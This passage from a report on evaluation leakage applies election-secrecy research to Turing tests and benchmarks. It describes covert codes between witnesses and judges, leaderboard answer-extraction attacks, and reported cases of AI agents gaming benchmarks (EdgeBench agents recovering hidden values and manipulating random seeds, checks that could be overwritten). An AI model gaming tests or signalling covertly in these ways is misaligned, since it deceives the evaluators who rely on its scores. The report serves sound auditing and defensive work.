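The result can reveal votes however well the system hides the ballots. If everyone votes yes, the total reveals every vote. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Mallory vote, and yes wins by two votes to one. If Alice and Mallory tell each other how they voted, they can work out Bob's vote. Under definitions of ballot privacy, such cases don't count as violations, because no system that announces a total can avoid them. Juels and colleagues conclude that coercion resistance always depends on the attacker's uncertainty about other voters. For example, if the attacker knows that exactly 100 other people will vote, a total of 101 votes shows that the target voted too.

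When voters rank candidates in order of preference, the ranking can also serve as a signature that identifies the voter. Three candidates allow only six complete rankings, so in a large election many people will probably cast each one. Ten candidates allow 10! = 3,628,800. A vote buyer can demand first place for one candidate and assign each seller a different ordering of the other nine, choosing from 9! = 362,880 possibilities. If officials publish all the ballots, even without names, the buyer can check whether each assigned ranking appears.

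This check fails only if someone else happens to cast the same ordering. Suppose 125,000 other voters each choose one of the ten-candidate orderings at random. The chance that at least one of them matches a given ordering is:

1 − (1 − 1/3,628,800)^125,000 ≈ 3.4%

If officials publish the ballots separately for a district with 1,000 other voters, the chance falls to about 0.03%. Real voters don't choose at random, but a buyer can avoid the orderings that other voters are likely to choose.

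Benaloh, Moran and colleagues (2008), in *Shuffle-Sum*, call this the "Italian attack" and note that an Australian Senate ballot typically has about 70 candidates. Williams, Baltz and Stewart (2024), in *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections*, studied instant-runoff elections, a common kind of ranked election with one winner. They found no evidence that anyone had bought votes this way, although a voter in Aspen, Colorado, had used a ranking to find his own ballot. Most of these elections had too few candidates for the scheme to work. But in a simulation of San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election, which had six candidates and very detailed published results, more than 95% of randomly chosen orderings matched no genuine ballot.

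The third leak uses random numbers. Some voting machines encrypt each vote and post it publicly so that anyone can check the count. The encryption includes a random number, so two yes votes look different. In *On Subliminal Channels in Encrypt-on-Cast Voting Systems*, Feldman and Benaloh explain how a corrupted machine can exploit this by encrypting the same vote with different random numbers until a short code computed from the result ends in the bits it is programmed to send. Sending 10 bits takes about 1,024 tries, which is easy for a computer, and 10 bits are enough to identify one voter among 1,000 by their place in line. The machine still records every vote correctly, and an outsider sees nothing unusual.

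Feldman and Benaloh propose fixing this by having independent trustees choose the random numbers before the election, in a way anyone can verify afterwards. But the machine can still send a few bits by changing some votes. It tries each valid choice in a race until one produces the required digits. In their example, revealing one voter's identity this way requires altering 3 ballots out of 1,000. Even if 5% of voters audit their ballots, the machine has more than an 85% chance of escaping detection.

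The ranking and the random number both leak because someone can choose among many messages that the rules accept equally. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their model because free text makes such leaks too easy. A buyer can tell a voter to write in a random string of letters and then look for it in the published results. Almost everything people type in a Turing test is also free text.

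### The witness as a vote seller

These papers are about elections, and applying them to blind tests of AI is this report's own inference. In a blind test, the judge corresponds to the observer, the candidates to the voters, and each candidate's identity to a vote. A person who wants the judge to recognize them is like a vote seller.

| Level | In an election | In a blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot privacy | An observer can't tell whether two voters swapped votes. | The judge can't tell whether two candidates swapped places, except through the abilities being tested. |
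| Receipt-freeness | A voter can't prove a vote, even willingly. | A candidate can't prove its identity, even willingly. |
| Coercion resistance | An attacker can't tell whether a voter obeyed. | An outsider can't tell whether a candidate obeyed. |

Hiding the candidates' names provides at most the first level. A test with a willing human witness also needs the second level, because the rest of the conversation is irrelevant if the witness can prove their identity.

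Such collusion makes the machine look worse than it is. Suppose a machine would normally win half of its three-party games, but the human and the judge share a signal in one game in ten. The machine loses all of those games, so its win rate falls to 45%, which could be enough to fail it in a large study. GPT-4.5's win rate would have fallen from 73% to 50% if the human and the judge had colluded in nearly a third of its games.

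A human who wants the machine to win can act like a machine without sending a signal. Many players imitated bots for fun in *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. A developer could pay witnesses to do the same, or to answer at random or stay silent, similar to the attacks Juels and colleagues describe. The third level matters because the developer would need evidence that the witnesses had obeyed.

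In a blind vote on chatbots, the developer would probably play the part of the vote seller. It could train its model to use a certain harmless phrase and tell supporters to vote for any answer containing it. Supporters could then recognize the model without training a classifier.

### Why free conversation allows receipts

Suppose a human witness and a judge meet before the test and write four lists of 32 ordinary words each, such as foods, animals, cities and hobbies. They agree on one word from each list, and the witness mentions all four during the conversation. There are 32⁴ = 2²⁰ possible combinations, so this is a 20-bit code. A machine that picked one word at random from each list would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching all four.

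The transcript would look like a chat about lunch and pets. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025 preprint), so the conversation wouldn't stand out. The code is also much longer than it needs to be. Even if it were a single word from one list, a machine choosing at random from that list would match it only about 3% of the time.

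A witness can produce a receipt without having met the judge. Many people know that commercial chatbots refuse to say certain things, so saying one of them is evidence of being human. Players of *Human or Not?* tried to prove they were human by swearing or saying things that bots usually avoid. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study of a Turing test in Finland, lists five ways in which participants identified their partners, one of which was judging by the "known or presumed" abilities and limits of language models.

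This receipt is weaker than a secret code because a machine without the same restrictions can copy it. Refusals are relevant evidence when testing whether a particular commercial chatbot can pass for a person, but they are a side channel when testing how well a model can imitate human conversation, because they mostly reveal the developer's policy.

Efforts to suppress such statements can also reveal information. *Human or Not?* checked every message for abuse, filtering out offending messages from bots but ending the conversation when a person sent one. A sudden ending could therefore have shown that the partner was human, though this inference was less reliable because the designers had also programmed some bots to leave when "offended".

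Shared background may work as a receipt without anyone planning it. In Jones and Bergen's preprint, Llama 3.1 with a persona won 65% of its games with online workers but only 45% with students at one university. The researchers had included the current psychology courses in the prompt for the student games, but students know many other things about their campus that could have exposed the model. However, ELIZA also won less often with students (18%, compared with 27% with online workers), so the students may simply have been better judges.

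### What the remedies cost

Organizers can forbid contact before the test, as Kurzweil and Kapor's rules partly do by excluding people whom the judges know. This makes it harder to agree on a secret code, but organizers can't easily verify that two people have never been in touch. It also doesn't stop people from signaling that they are human by making statements that everyone knows chatbots avoid.

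Random recruitment and matching make it less likely that two people who share a code will meet. If 10% of participants know the code, a randomly chosen judge and human witness will both know it in about 1% of games. Jones and Bergen assigned roles and partners at random. Random recruitment also prevents organizers from picking expert judges, who might question the machine more effectively. The protection disappears if someone posts the code where most participants will see it. *Human or Not?* was especially vulnerable to such a post because it required no registration and let people play as often as they liked.

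Payments are harder to get right. Paying witnesses a bonus when the judge recognizes them as human gives them a reason to use a receipt, but without the bonus they may be bored or uncooperative, which helps the machine. *Human or Not?* never told players what their partner had guessed, to avoid encouraging them to imitate bots, but many imitated bots anyway. Jannai and colleagues suggest a ranking that penalizes people whom others mistake for bots. That might reduce the imitation, but it would also reward anyone who found a reliable way to prove they were human.

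Hill argues that any objective given to the human witness will lead to maneuvering, and suggests a test in which neither the person nor the machine knows they are being tested. A person who doesn't know about the test has no reason to send a signal. But Hill also asks whether the human would still serve any purpose in such a test. Organizers would also have to use people's conversations without first telling them why.

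A third party could reword every message before the judge sees it, which would remove signals in spelling, punctuation and exact phrasing, much as Feldman and Benaloh's trustees take the choice of random numbers away from the machine. Signals in the content would remain, because a faithful rewording of a message about soup still mentions soup. Rewording would also remove style, the reason interrogators most often give for their verdicts, and if a language model did it, the human might sound like a machine.

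Restricting the answers works better, as long as the limit applies to the whole conversation. Ten questions of taste with four options each allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, which is enough for the same 20-bit code. Some voting systems encrypt and count each race separately so that nobody can see one voter's pattern across the whole ballot. The equivalent in a Turing test would be to show each answer to a different judge, but then no judge could ask a follow-up question or notice that a witness had contradicted itself.

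A shorter ballot format can make individual votes much harder to identify. Williams and colleagues consider a buyer who wants 1,500 identifiable votes in an election like Oakland's 2022 contest for mayor, with ten candidates and about 125,000 voters. They assume that officials publish every ranking, including any places left blank, and that voters are equally likely to cast each possible ballot. If voters can rank all ten candidates, the buyer needs about 1,501 votes. If voters can rank only five, Williams and colleagues calculate that the buyer needs about 10,710.

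Even that second figure understates the protection, because the buyer would run out of different ballots to assign. By their own count, only 5,508 of the possible five-place ballots put the buyer's candidate first, and under the same assumptions, using all of them would yield only about 770 identifiable votes. But limiting the rankings can also change who wins, just as limiting what a witness can say changes what a Turing test measures.

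Publishing only aggregate results gives less protection in a Turing test than in an election, because the judge has already read the conversation. An outsider who has paid a witness would still find it harder to check what the witness wrote. But other researchers would also be unable to examine the transcripts, as Hager and colleagues examined the ones that Jones and Bergen had published.

*Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023) describes the same trade-off for elections, where detailed results help people detect manipulation but can link voters to their votes. Australia's electoral commission used to withhold most of the rankings cast by voters who had chosen their own order, but it began releasing complete data after groups pressed for more transparency. Williams and colleagues point out that detailed data can also help expose vote buying, since investigators could look for large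 numbers of unusual rankings that share a first choice and each appear only once.

Cryptography can partly resolve this trade-off in elections. Benaloh and colleagues' system counts ranked ballots while they are still encrypted and lets anyone verify each step without seeing the individual rankings. The standard version publishes each candidate's total in every round, which can still allow some coercion when there are many candidates. A Turing test has no equivalent, because a human judge must read a conversation to assess it.

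### Where the analogy breaks

The public needs only the result of an election, but the judge in a Turing test needs evidence about each witness from the conversation itself. If the conversation revealed nothing about who was who, judges would have to guess, and every machine would win about half the time. Organizers therefore want to block some kinds of evidence and keep others. Election theorists can specify exactly what may be revealed, because the rules state which result officials will announce, but nobody has a comparably exact definition of what a conversation should reveal.

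Deniability must also have a different source than it does in voting. A voter can vote one way and claim to have voted another, so a buyer can't rely on the voter's word. A human witness can't choose to be a machine, so the human's evidence proves nothing only if the machine can produce the same evidence.

Organizers can sometimes arrange this by giving the machine the information people would have. *Human or Not?* gave its bots the local time, weather and news, and Jones and Bergen told their models how much the online workers were paid. This works for facts the organizers know about, but it can't protect against a code that only the witness and the judge know.

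## How much should a tester reveal?

A tester has to choose how much to reveal. Buyers and regulators want detailed results so that they can judge a candidate, but the same details may help the next candidate pass without the ability being tested. Information design, a branch of economics, studies what to reveal and to whom.

### Tests as signals

Economists describe a test as a Blackwell experiment, which is a table that gives the probability of each result for each possible hidden state. If the hidden state is whether a model can repair software, and the results are pass and fail, the table has only two independent numbers, the pass rate for models that can repair software and the pass rate for models that can't.

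*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses an experiment and a receiver who sees both the choice and the result before acting. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30% of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always finds the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, or 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

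A developer that picks its own benchmark is in a similar position to the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, though they don't discuss AI tests. Suppose the 30% of models that have some ability all pass a test, and a side channel lets 3/7 of the others pass too. Then 60% of models pass and half of those have the ability, so a buyer who accepts any model at even odds will accept every model that passes. A buyer who wrongly thinks the test is sound is in more danger, because the developer could use a test that every model passes. The theory also assumes that the sender can't hide a result. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes only the best result breaks that assumption.

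In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a tester who wants the same thing as the buyer should reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best when the tester's payoff is a convex function of the buyer's belief, meaning that the tester gains on average when the belief moves towards certainty in either direction. This condition holds when the tester and buyer want the same thing, because better information never makes the buyer's decisions worse on average. The result may not carry over to real tests, because candidates can often change the evidence, which the defendants in the model can't do.

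### Candidates who can fake the result

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) adds an agent who wants approval and can secretly change what the test measures, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. Its main example is the defeat device, software that lowers a car's emissions only during testing. The tester designs the test knowing that agents can do this.

A made-up example shows the main result. Ability runs from 0 to 100, and the tester wants to approve everyone at 40 or above and no one else. Faking each point of ability takes effort worth 1/20 of the value of approval, so candidates will fake at most 20 points. If the pass mark is 40, everyone from 20 up will pass. If the tester raises it to 60, candidates below 40 give up, and the tester approves exactly the right people because those between 40 and 60 fake the difference.

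Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that every optimal test in their model relies on it. If faking is easier, even the highest possible pass mark may not keep the wrong candidates out. Suppose each faked point takes effort worth 1/80 of the value of approval. A candidate at 30 would then fake a score of 100, since the effort is worth only 7/8 of that value. The tester can prevent this by giving candidates who score 30 a one-in-eight chance of approval, which leaves them just as well off being honest. If faking takes no effort, no test in the model gives useful information unless the tester can detect faking.

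For AI evaluations, closing a side channel is more useful than raising the pass mark. A higher mark corrects for cheating only if able candidates cheat too. In the example, a candidate with an ability of 50 who refuses to fake fails a plain pass mark of 60. Perez-Richet and Skreta's version gives candidates just below the mark a random chance of approval, but that honest candidate would still pass only half the time.

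Their model also assumes that the tester knows what faking costs. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied gaming in *Muddled Information* (2019) and later studied how a tester should respond to it. In the later work, as Perez-Richet and Skreta summarize it, candidates differ in both the quality the tester wants to measure and their private ability to game the test. Information about gaming ability then tends to displace information about quality.

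Suppose candidates have a true ability of 40 or 70, and some can add 30 points by gaming the test. A score of 70 could come from an honest strong candidate or a weak one who games. If everyone could add 30 points, the scores would be 70 and 100, and a reader could subtract 30. Gaming distorts comparisons most when candidates differ in how well they do it and nobody knows by how much. This is a reason to publish how each developer ran its model, even if the questions stay secret.

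### Scores that give away the answers

A score reveals information about the hidden answers because it depends on them. Machine learning contests often publish the questions, keep the answers secret, and tell contestants how each submission scored. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered a contest's entire answer key from these scores.

The contest used log-loss. For each question, the contestant assigns a probability to every possible answer, and log-loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right one. Whitehill's smallest example has two questions with three possible answers each, so there are nine possible keys. On the first question, the contestant gives answers A and B probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹, and C the rest. On the second, A and B get e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴, and C again gets the rest. Each key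 then produces a different log-loss:

| | Second answer is A | Second answer is B | Second answer is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First answer is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First answer is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the contest reports a loss of 3, the answers must be A and B.

Whitehill tried this in a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions. Contestants had to sort 512 medical images into three categories for cervical cancer screening. Most of Whitehill's submissions used specially chosen probabilities for six images and gave each category 1/3 for every other unsolved image, so that the loss from those other images was known. Six images have 3⁶ = 729 possible keys, which a computer can easily check. After fewer than 100 submissions, Whitehill had a perfect score and fourth place out of 848, without training any program to classify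 the images. The final ranking included new images, and Whitehill fell to 225th.

Each of these six-image scores leaked about 9.5 bits, by the measure used for side channels. Whitehill couldn't do the same with seven images, because some of the 2,187 possible losses were too close together to tell apart. Reporting scores less precisely would therefore have slowed the attack.

Rounding doesn't stop a cruder attack described by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*. For a test of yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

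1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score better than 50%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept sets did.

Suppose the test has 4,000 questions and the attacker makes 1,000 random submissions. About half will score above 50%, with an average of about 50.6%. They do so by luck, but they still match the hidden answers slightly more often than not. If the attacker takes the majority answer to each question across these 500 submissions, the small advantages add up, and the combined answers should be about 61% correct. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the site rounds scores to steps of 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, or about 1.6 percentage points here.

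They also simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attack greatly improved the public score, but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Testers can therefore detect the attack with questions that never affect the public score, as happened in Whitehill's contest.

### A leaderboard that reveals less

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a contestant clearly beats their own previous best. The organizer first chooses a margin, such as 1 percentage point, and then handles each submission as follows:

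1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the contestant's best published error rate.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose a contestant's best error rate is 30%. If they submit an entry with a 29.4% error rate, the leaderboard still shows 30% because the improvement is less than a full point. An entry with a 28.6% error rate improves on the best by more than a point, so the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to 29%.

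The majority-vote attack depends on knowing which random submissions did slightly better than the others, but the Ladder gives all the unsuccessful ones the same reply. With a margin of 1 point, the published rate can also improve on only about 100 occasions, however many submissions the contestant makes. On an ordinary leaderboard, the gain from the attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 makes the gain about ten times as large. With 4,000 questions, the same increase raises the Ladder's worst-case error by only about 11%.

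Choosing a margin in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates one from how much the new and old submissions differ across questions. They admit that its statistical test is partly a rule of thumb, because contestants choose later submissions in response to earlier scores. When they rescored the 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest this way, the rankings barely changed, so honest contestants would have lost little.

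The Ladder has other drawbacks. A contestant gets no credit for a small but real improvement and can't tell whether a change made things worse. The Ladder also depends on each contestant having only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

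Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why repeated testing sometimes does little harm. Developers who only check whether a new version scores well above their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work. The danger comes from acting on small differences in the score, as an automated search for the best version does.

### Agents that learn from feedback

Agents can now carry out such attacks themselves. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, contains 134 tasks on which an agent works for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and getting feedback. One task was to predict fluid flow behind a cylinder. During development, the test reported the absolute error for each hidden case. An agent treated these errors as equations and solved for the hidden values, using more than 400 submissions.

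Two guesses are enough to find a single number from the reported errors. If a guess of 0 is off by 3, the number is 3 or −3. If a second guess of 10 is off by 7, the number must be 3. When one reported error covers many hidden numbers, the agent needs more guesses, which may be why it made so many.

The agent then submitted a table of the recovered values and scored 1.000. The best submission that actually modeled the physics scored 0.165, and Shao and colleagues call the difference of 0.835 the score inflation gap. The comparison is imperfect because it is between two methods, not between the same agent with and without the detailed feedback. But a lookup table requires no physics, so nearly all the uncertainty is about how well the agent would have scored honestly.

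Repeated attempts can inflate a score even if the feedback reveals no answers. In a task based on the game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed so that its scores would vary more, giving it a better chance of a lucky high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. In another task, teaching a simulated robot to walk, the test always used the same random seed. One run scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes.

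*EdgeBench* revised or dropped the affected tasks, so these results aren't in its official scores. It also limited the number and frequency of submissions, combined feedback that had been too detailed, and scored variable behavior on several hidden seeds. It couldn't remove feedback altogether because the benchmark is meant to measure how well agents learn from it. Basing the final score on new cases that had never produced feedback would be fairer. An agent that had learned the physics would still do well on them, but a lookup table wouldn't help.

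### Hiding which tasks will count

Even if no answers leak, a developer who knows which tasks are on a test can train for those and neglect others. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between a developer who wants a high score and a tester who wants a model that is good at every task that matters to society. There are many such tasks, some more important than others, and the tester knows only some of them. The tester first announces how it will choose and score tasks, then the developer chooses a model, and finally the tester runs the test.

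If the tester publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer's reward depends only on those tasks, so the test itself gives the developer no reason to improve on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such list that leaves a task out, there are cases in which the developer's best choice isn't the best one for society. Their proof relies on a missing task so important that it outweighs all the others. Some public tests may still work, because training for the listed tasks may also improve performance on the rest.

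Now suppose that the tester draws one task at random from a secret list. The developer has to prepare for whatever it thinks might be on the list, including tasks that the tester has never heard of. The resulting loss has an upper bound:

Loss ≤ 4B × distance between the developer's expectations and what matters

The loss is how far the chosen model falls short of the best possible one, averaged over all tasks and weighted by their importance. B is the largest difference the choice of model can make on a single task. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move for the developer's expectations to match the true importance of each task. If they already match, the loss is zero.

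One task gives a very noisy score, so a tester would rather use several. But in a series of tests, each round reveals more of the tester's list. The developer learns which tasks the tester tends to use and can neglect the others. After the developer has seen m tasks out of a total of F, Truong and colleagues' bound becomes:

Loss ≤ 4Bm / (m + F)

The derivation assumes that the developer knows about all F tasks and starts with accurate expectations, held as firmly as if it had already seen F tasks. After it sees m more tasks, its expectations are a weighted average, with weight F/(m + F) on the original expectations and m/(m + F) on the frequencies it has observed. Their distance from the truth is therefore at most m/(m + F).

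Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and ten rounds of testing. The last column assumes that scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4:

| Tasks per round | Tasks seen after ten rounds | Bound on the loss | Standard error of one round's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04B | 0.40 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.19B | 0.18 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67B | 0.09 |
| 50 | 500 | 1.33B | 0.06 |

Going from twenty tasks to five cuts the bound from 0.67B to 0.19B, but about quadruples the variance of each score and doubles its standard error. With five tasks, a difference of 0.2 between two models could easily be luck. With fifty, scores vary much less, but the bound adds no guarantee, because the loss can never exceed B anyway.

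These worst-case bounds are looser than necessary. No task's score can change by more than B, so the same proof works with 2B in place of 4B, which halves every figure in the third column. In a simulation that Truong and colleagues built from 400 MMLU-Pro questions, the loss from leakage stayed around 0.006 or less. Showing more tasks per round made the loss grow faster, which supports the direction of the effect, but the simulation doesn't suggest that real losses come close to the bounds.

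The assumption about the developer's starting expectations matters more. As worded, the theorem gives those expectations the weight of only one observation, not F. The bound would then already be 2B after one task, which guarantees nothing. Even the single-task version requires a well-informed developer. If a developer overlooks a quarter of what matters, its starting distance is at least 0.25, so the original bound is already B before any task leaks. Secrecy can make a developer prepare for everything it considers important, but doesn't help it find what it has overlooked.

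A tester can also keep looking for gaps and add the missing kinds of task. In the simulation, the loss then rose at first and later fell. Truong and colleagues give a rough formula for the best number of tasks per round when the tester corrects a share ρ of its list each time:

Best number = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the task scores. With 1,000 tasks, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a tenth of the list corrected each round, this gives about four tasks. The formula adds the variance to the loss and treats a unit of each as equally bad, so it is better for seeing which factors matter than for choosing an exact number. A tester who corrects the list faster can reveal more. But correction is slow in practice. HELM, a broad public evaluation from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

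### Can outsiders trust a secret test?

Keeping a test's questions secret makes it harder for candidates to cheat, but also harder for outsiders to check the test. They can't look for errors in the answer key, clues in the wording or faults in the grader, all of which researchers have found in public benchmarks. The same faults may therefore last longer in a secret test.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, also warns about conflicts of interest. Some companies that run private tests also sell services to the developers they rank, and could shape a test in paying clients' favor, deliberately or not. For example, experts who write a client's training examples and later grade models' answers may prefer answers that resemble their own.

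A private test may not stay private from developers. To test a commercial model, a tester usually has to send every question to the developer's servers. The developer could record them all, whereas a human examinee could remember only some. A developer whose models have taken many private tests may then know questions that its smaller rivals and the public don't.

Truong and colleagues propose splitting a benchmark into its content and its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring thresholds, which the tester should keep secret. The design includes what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does, which the tester should publish. They compare existing tests on both counts:

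| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions test | Active questions are secret | Detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition test | Secret images, often even afterwards | Published procedures, with few details of particular tasks |
| SEAL, Scale AI's private leaderboards | Secret | Broad categories only |
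| HELM | Public | Public |

Publishing a test's design while keeping its questions secret fits the theory of information design. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a judge can interpret the evidence because the judge knows how often the investigation incriminates innocent people. Someone using a test score likewise needs to know how often candidates without the ability pass, but doesn't need to see the questions. Unlike the judge, who knows the true rates, that person has to rely on the rates the tester reports. An independent auditor with access to the questions could check those rates without making the questions public.

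A tester should also decide what to tell each audience. A buyer may need results by topic and an estimate of error, while a developer who will submit again may need only an overall score. If the tester publishes everything, the developer gets the buyer's information too. In Whitehill's contest, the most precise feedback went to people who could use it to raise their scores.

### Hashed answers and rotating questions

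Hashing lets a tester publish a way to check answers without publishing the answers. A hash function turns text into a string of characters from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. The tester publishes each question with the hash of its answer, and anyone can hash their own answer and see whether the hashes match. Unlike BrowseComp's encrypted answers, a hashed answer has no key to find.

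This works only if the answer is hard to guess. For a question with four options, an agent can hash all four and see which one matches. A tester can choose a slow hash function, but if each attempt takes a minute, a single processor can still go through a list of 10,000 chemical names in a week. A capable model could finish much sooner by trying the most likely names first. Even a small difference in spelling also produces a completely different hash, so the method can't grade an essay or a software repair.

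Published hashes also remove the Ladder's protection, because a candidate can use them to check each answer privately, as often as it likes. They suit an honest developer that wants to test its own model on a sensitive subject, where publishing the answers could be dangerous. But they are a poor basis for a public ranking, since a developer could find the answers by trial and error or lie about its score.

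Hashing can do more for trust if the tester hashes the whole test. The tester publishes one hash of all the questions, answers and scoring rules before any candidate takes the test, and releases the originals after retiring the test. Anyone can then confirm that the tester didn't change them after seeing the results. The hashed file must include enough random text that nobody can guess its contents. The hash doesn't show that the questions were fair or that the tester kept them from favored developers, but outsiders can look for faults once they have the originals.

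Testers can release old questions if they regularly replace them with new ones. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month using recent sources. Old answers are then useless to a candidate, and outsiders can examine the retired questions. But scores from different months are harder to compare because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Writing new questions also takes continual work.

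Rotation also doesn't stop developers from learning what kinds of questions to expect, as VSI-Bench's templates showed. In the evaluation game, Truong and colleagues draw new tasks every round, but the leakage bound still rises because the tasks come from the same narrow list. To keep developers working on what the test leaves out, the tester has to add new kinds of tasks as well as new questions.

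## How can an evaluation be audited for leaks?

Auditing an evaluation for leaks means examining the whole protocol, preferably before publishing a score. Even if the questions are secret and regularly replaced, the candidate may be able to read the answer file or edit a folder the grader relies on. Researchers have built checklists, attack programs and trace readers that each cover part of the audit. The table arranges them into one procedure. The order and the fifth step are proposals, while the rest draws on published methods.

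| Step | What the tester does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the ability that the score is meant to show | Established |
| 2 | List every channel into the candidate, the grader and the judge | Established for candidates and graders, proposed here for judges |
| 3 | Run skill-free baselines | Established |
| 4 | Search for exploits | Published, but new |
| 5 | Swap the candidates' identities and see whether verdicts change | Proposed here |
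| 6 | Read traces | Established |
| 7 | Remove each leak and rerun | Some testers do it |
| 8 | Report the audit along with the score | Recommended, seldom done in full |
| 9 | Repeat after any change | Recommended |

A made-up benchmark of 200 office tasks shows how the steps fit together. In 160 tasks, an agent works through a folder of company records and writes its result to a file, which a program grades. In the other 40, the agent writes a memo, and an AI judge compares it with a professional's memo without being told which is which. One agent passes 110 of the file tasks and 20 of the memo tasks, so it scores 65%.

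### Stating the claim and listing the channels

An audit starts by stating what the evaluation claims to measure, because that determines what counts as a shortcut. For the office benchmark, the claim might be that the agent can work out answers from company records and write memos as good as a professional's. Searching the records is then part of the job, but copying a finished answer is a shortcut.

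Next, the tester lists every path by which information or control could reach the candidate or grader. Shao and colleagues sort these paths into five kinds: answers available from outside sources, hidden state such as files, patterns in generated tasks, feedback on earlier attempts, and the grading process. If the test uses a judge, the tester also lists anything that might identify a candidate, such as answer order, response times, layout and file names.

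For each path, the tester should record separately whether the candidate can read the path and whether the candidate can change it. SWE-Lancer, a programming test, kept its checks in a password-protected archive inside the agent's environment. The password stopped agents from reading the checks but not from overwriting them, so an agent could score 100% by replacing them with checks that always pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this flaw and also a leak that a search of the files would miss. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

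Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 10 items on whether a task requires the ability it is meant to measure, 20 on whether the grading is correct, and 13 on reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven, faulty grading in seven, and incomplete reporting in all ten.

The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One kind of attack sends a database a SLEEP command to make it pause. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This flaw had inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. The researchers had built CVE-Bench themselves and knew its code well, so an outsider using the same checklist might find less.

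Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, offer a second checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions about isolation, handling of the candidate's output, AI judges, text matching, scoring logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Many of the questions are very specific, such as whether crashed tasks still count in the total. This list is better for finding ways to attack a test, while Zhu and colleagues' list also covers whether tasks are solvable and what to report.

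AI programs can now do much of the reading in an audit. BenchGuard, described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), compares each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment, and passes any contradictions to experts. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran a similar program on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them. When they checked its findings against 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently, the program had found 14.

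Most of these problems probably aren't leaks. The program's highest severity grade is for faults that make a task unsolvable, and removing the affected tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. An auditor still needs to fix them, because someone who looks only for leaks will make only corrections that lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that half of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, had errors. Without them, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

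### Running candidates that can't do the task

The easiest experiment is to submit an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. In the tasks it passes, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that understands the rules and refuses also passes, so these tasks are worth keeping, but the grader should check that the agent told the customer why it refused.

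Another baseline, an agent that copies out the whole database, passes a few more of the airline tasks because the grader only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply. For written questions, the tester can train a classifier on only part of each question, as researchers did with natural language inference.

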